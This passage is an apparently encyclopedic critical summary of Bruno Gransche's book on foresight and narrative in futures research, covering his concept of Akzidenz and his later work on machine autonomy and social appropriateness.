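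Gransche disputes interpreters' reputation for looking only backwards. He argues that the ending of a story changes what its beginning meant, and that people constantly rewrite the past to suit the future they expect (pp. 298–301). After a revolution, for instance, the new rulers retell the country's history as leading up to it. He wants interpreters to study what a society presumes about its future. A presumption, in the sense he takes from Leibniz, is something people treat as true until someone proves otherwise, as a court does with a defendant's innocence (pp. 302–303). Martin Gessmann, his first examiner, had proposed collective memory as a subject for hermeneutics, and Gransche adds collective expectation (pp. 307–308). Much of this overlaps with Gransche's earlier theme of present futures and with Grunwald's call to interpret them.

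Gransche's boldest example concerns nuclear waste (pp. 238–240). The sociologist Ulrich Beck reports that the US Congress asked a commission how to warn people ten thousand years from now about buried waste, and that its members thought they could make themselves understood for two thousand years at most. Gransche points out that people still know the story of the Trojan horse after about 2,800 years, and suggests that the commission may have lacked experts on narrative. In fact, the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed to American nuclear planners in 1984 that they use invented legends and rituals to keep people away from the site. The story of the Trojan horse was also lucky to survive, and nobody knows how many warnings have been forgotten.

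There is better evidence that stories can save lives. A tsunami devastated the Indonesian island of Simeulue in 1907, and the islanders kept telling their children about it. After the earthquake of December 2004 they ran for the hills, and by most accounts only seven of about 78,000 died. This strongly supports Gransche's idea of collective memory. But the islanders had inherited a forecast (after a strong earthquake the sea may draw back and return) along with an instruction, so their story does not show how to manage without anticipation.

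Stories can also mislead. Gransche holds that every technology brings its own kind of accident, and that the typical accident of storytelling is that people overlook or distort whatever does not fit a story even as an interruption (pp. 310–311). One remedy is to collect several stories about the same matter from people with different interests, as good scenario workshops already do. Another is to check statistics. Researchers found the 70,000 deaths of summer 2003 by comparing mortality with the years 1998 to 2002, when hardly anyone had a story about the disaster. This example is awkward for Gransche's aim of leading futures research beyond statistics.

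### Akzidenz

Gransche proposes the concept of Akzidenz as a remedy for such blind spots. The concept goes back to Aristotle's term for features a thing can lose without ceasing to be what it is, such as the blue colour of a rectangle. Aristotle also used the term for chance, as when someone digs a hole for a plant and finds a treasure (pp. 315–316). The Latin *accidens* later came to mean a mishap as well, like "accident" in English. German has separate words for an accident (*Unfall*), chance (*Zufall*) and a sudden idea (*Einfall*, which can also mean an invasion), but all three contain the word for "fall".

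Gransche gathers these under Akzidenz, together with risk, luck, event and innovation. He defines Akzidenz minimally as whatever is neither impossible nor necessary or, more simply, whatever could also be otherwise (p. 317). Philosophers already call this "contingency", but he prefers the rarer term because readers bring fewer fixed associations to it (p. 320).

Gransche argues that the realm of Akzidenz has been growing throughout modern times (pp. 320–335). Philosophers gave up the belief in unchanging substances, and engineers made more and more of the world alterable. In 1962 John Gurdon raised living animals from gut cells, which showed that even a cell's specialisation can be reversed. Gransche's claim that Einstein's equation of mass and energy is incompatible with any lasting substance (p. 323) is weaker, because the total energy of a closed system stays the same when mass changes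 into other forms of energy. An increase in what people can alter also does not by itself mean more accidents, and using Akzidenz for both makes the two claims easy to confuse.

Gransche wants people to develop an awareness of Akzidenz. Anyone who considers one member of the family should also ask about the features of its relatives (p. 345). For an invention, this means asking how much of it was luck, what it will disrupt and whom it endangers. For an accident, it means asking what it has revealed. Here Gransche follows Martin Heidegger, who observed that people hardly notice a tool until it breaks (p. 327).

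Gransche borrows the idea of a family from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noted that games resemble one another in many overlapping ways without all sharing one feature. Such loose groupings are useful when the usual categories hide something, as they did during the long period when biologists counted fungi as plants. Gransche thinks that classing the atomic bomb as a very strong explosive made its effects seem calculable and so made its use possible. In his view, people who classed it with the causes of mutations would have had to rule out using it (p. 341). The historical claim is doubtful, since leaders who wanted the blast might well have used the bomb under any label, but the warning about hasty classification is sound.

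A concept that covers a car crash, a good idea and much of history may be too broad to guide any decision. Gransche replies that he is offering a tool for thinking, and that kinship only suggests where to look. One may guess that Ravi Coltrane's concerts are worth attending because he is the son of the saxophonist John Coltrane, but his talent does not follow from his parentage (p. 345). This defence is fair. The questions would be good ones to ask at the start of a project, but they are less help at the end, when somebody has to weigh a likely benefit against a possible harm.

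Gransche ends the book with three recommendations to futures researchers (pp. 384–385). They should drop the purely linear view of time, embrace accidents as well as uncertainty, and put fiction and narrative at the centre of their methods. Practitioners of backcasting, who work backwards in time, have already begun to drop the linear view. Accidents deserve more attention than they tend to get in a field that sells foresight, although people who study them will partly be looking for signs of the next one. Clancy's novel shows that a storyteller can imagine a possibility that officials neglect. But thriller writers have also described many attacks that never happened, and in 1994 nobody could have known which book to take seriously.

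### Reception and later work

No full review of the book has been found. The philosophy index PhilArchive lists one citation of the book and two of Gransche's 2014 article in the journal *Philosophische Rundschau* on philosophy and futures research. The index probably misses many citations by futures researchers, so the true figures may be higher.

Gransche returned to the critique of prediction in "The Oracle of Big Data" (2016), which questions the promise that large amounts of data will reveal the world directly and yield accurate foreknowledge. In 2019 he co-wrote a discussion paper on technology assessment with Grunwald and 21 others. It treats visions of technology as already having effects, for instance by attracting attention or coordinating research, much as the book treats present futures.

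None of Gransche's later titles listed by PhilArchive contains the word Akzidenz, but his interest in what words imply continues. In a 2024 article, he argues that "autonomy" is a metaphor when applied to machines, because only humans can choose to obey laws they have given themselves.

Gransche's main subject since 2022 has been social appropriateness, which he has studied with the philosopher Jacqueline Bellon. In *Vorausschauendes Denken* he had already complained that engineers model people as two-armed, two-legged emitters of speech and signs, who must then behave as the system requires (p. 336). He and Bellon ask instead how machines could take account of human manners. Their 2022 book sets out factors of appropriateness for designers of artificial assistants to consider, and in 2024 they edited *Technology Socialisation?*, a volume on social appropriateness and artificial systems.
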